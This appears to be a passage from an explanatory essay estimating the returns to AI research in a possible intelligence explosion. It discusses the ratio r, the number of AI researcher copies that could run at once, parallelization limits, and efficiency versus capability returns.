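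*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides growth in efficiency by growth in research staff to get a ratio, r, of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Its estimate of efficiency growth is based mainly on the cost of running models, combined with estimates for training. The chance that r is above one is 56% using this estimate alone and 40% when it is combined with the starting guess of 0.3. In the paper's simulations, the growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty about whether progress would keep accelerating. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

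The worked update has two weaknesses. First, a wider range allows for errors in either direction, but not for a known bias. Chan and colleagues point out that growing compute probably inflated past estimates of r, while leaving out improvements made after the main training probably lowered them. Second, the starting guess of 0.3 implies that only about one field in 190 has an r of 5 or more, yet economists have measured only a handful of fields and one of them, chips, has an r that high. A starting distribution that made extreme values more likely would give more weight to a high estimate for AI.

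### Copies, tests and researchers as the product

One way AI research differs in kind from research in other industries is that a company with enough chips can copy an AI researcher as often as it likes. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000 tokens. If expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million.

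Each copy of an AI model also starts with everything the original has learned, so forgetting, which flattened some factory learning curves, should be less of a problem for AI. Lockheed, by contrast, seems to have lost experience when its production slowed, and American housebuilders assemble a new team for almost every project.

However, no industry has ever added researchers on this scale. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a field can use only a limited number of researchers productively at once. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test some changes before they can plan others. Research workforces have usually grown too slowly to reach this limit, so past data can't show where it is.

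The limit can rise as researchers develop better ways to divide and coordinate their work. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual condition on r still applies. If it rises more slowly, progress may accelerate less or stop accelerating, even with r above one. Copies can share code and results easily, which should help, but they tend to share biases too. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

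Existing estimates are little help with this question. The averages that Chan and colleagues use include a λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This seems unlikely to remain true for millions of copies.

AI researchers can also often test a change to a small model within minutes, while plant breeders have to wait for a crop to grow. Faster tests speed up progress but don't necessarily raise r. In Muth's model of random search, the slope becomes steeper only if the number of attempts per researcher keeps rising. Better software could keep increasing that number for small experiments, but training a leading model can still take three months or more.

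Finally, AI can be both the researcher and the product. This is partly true of chips, because engineers use computers to design new chips. But people did most of that research, and companies decided how many to hire. An improvement in AI can both increase the number of researchers and make each one more capable. Records from other industries mostly show what happens when the number of researchers grows, so we can learn almost nothing from them about the effect of researchers who keep getting smarter.

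*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats these two effects separately. Greater efficiency provides more AI labor, while greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, because having many more copies can't make up for tasks that none of them can do. Using the length of tasks that AI models can complete, the paper estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns were above one in 49% of its simulations, though the paper warns against treating that share as a probability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of all the simulations.
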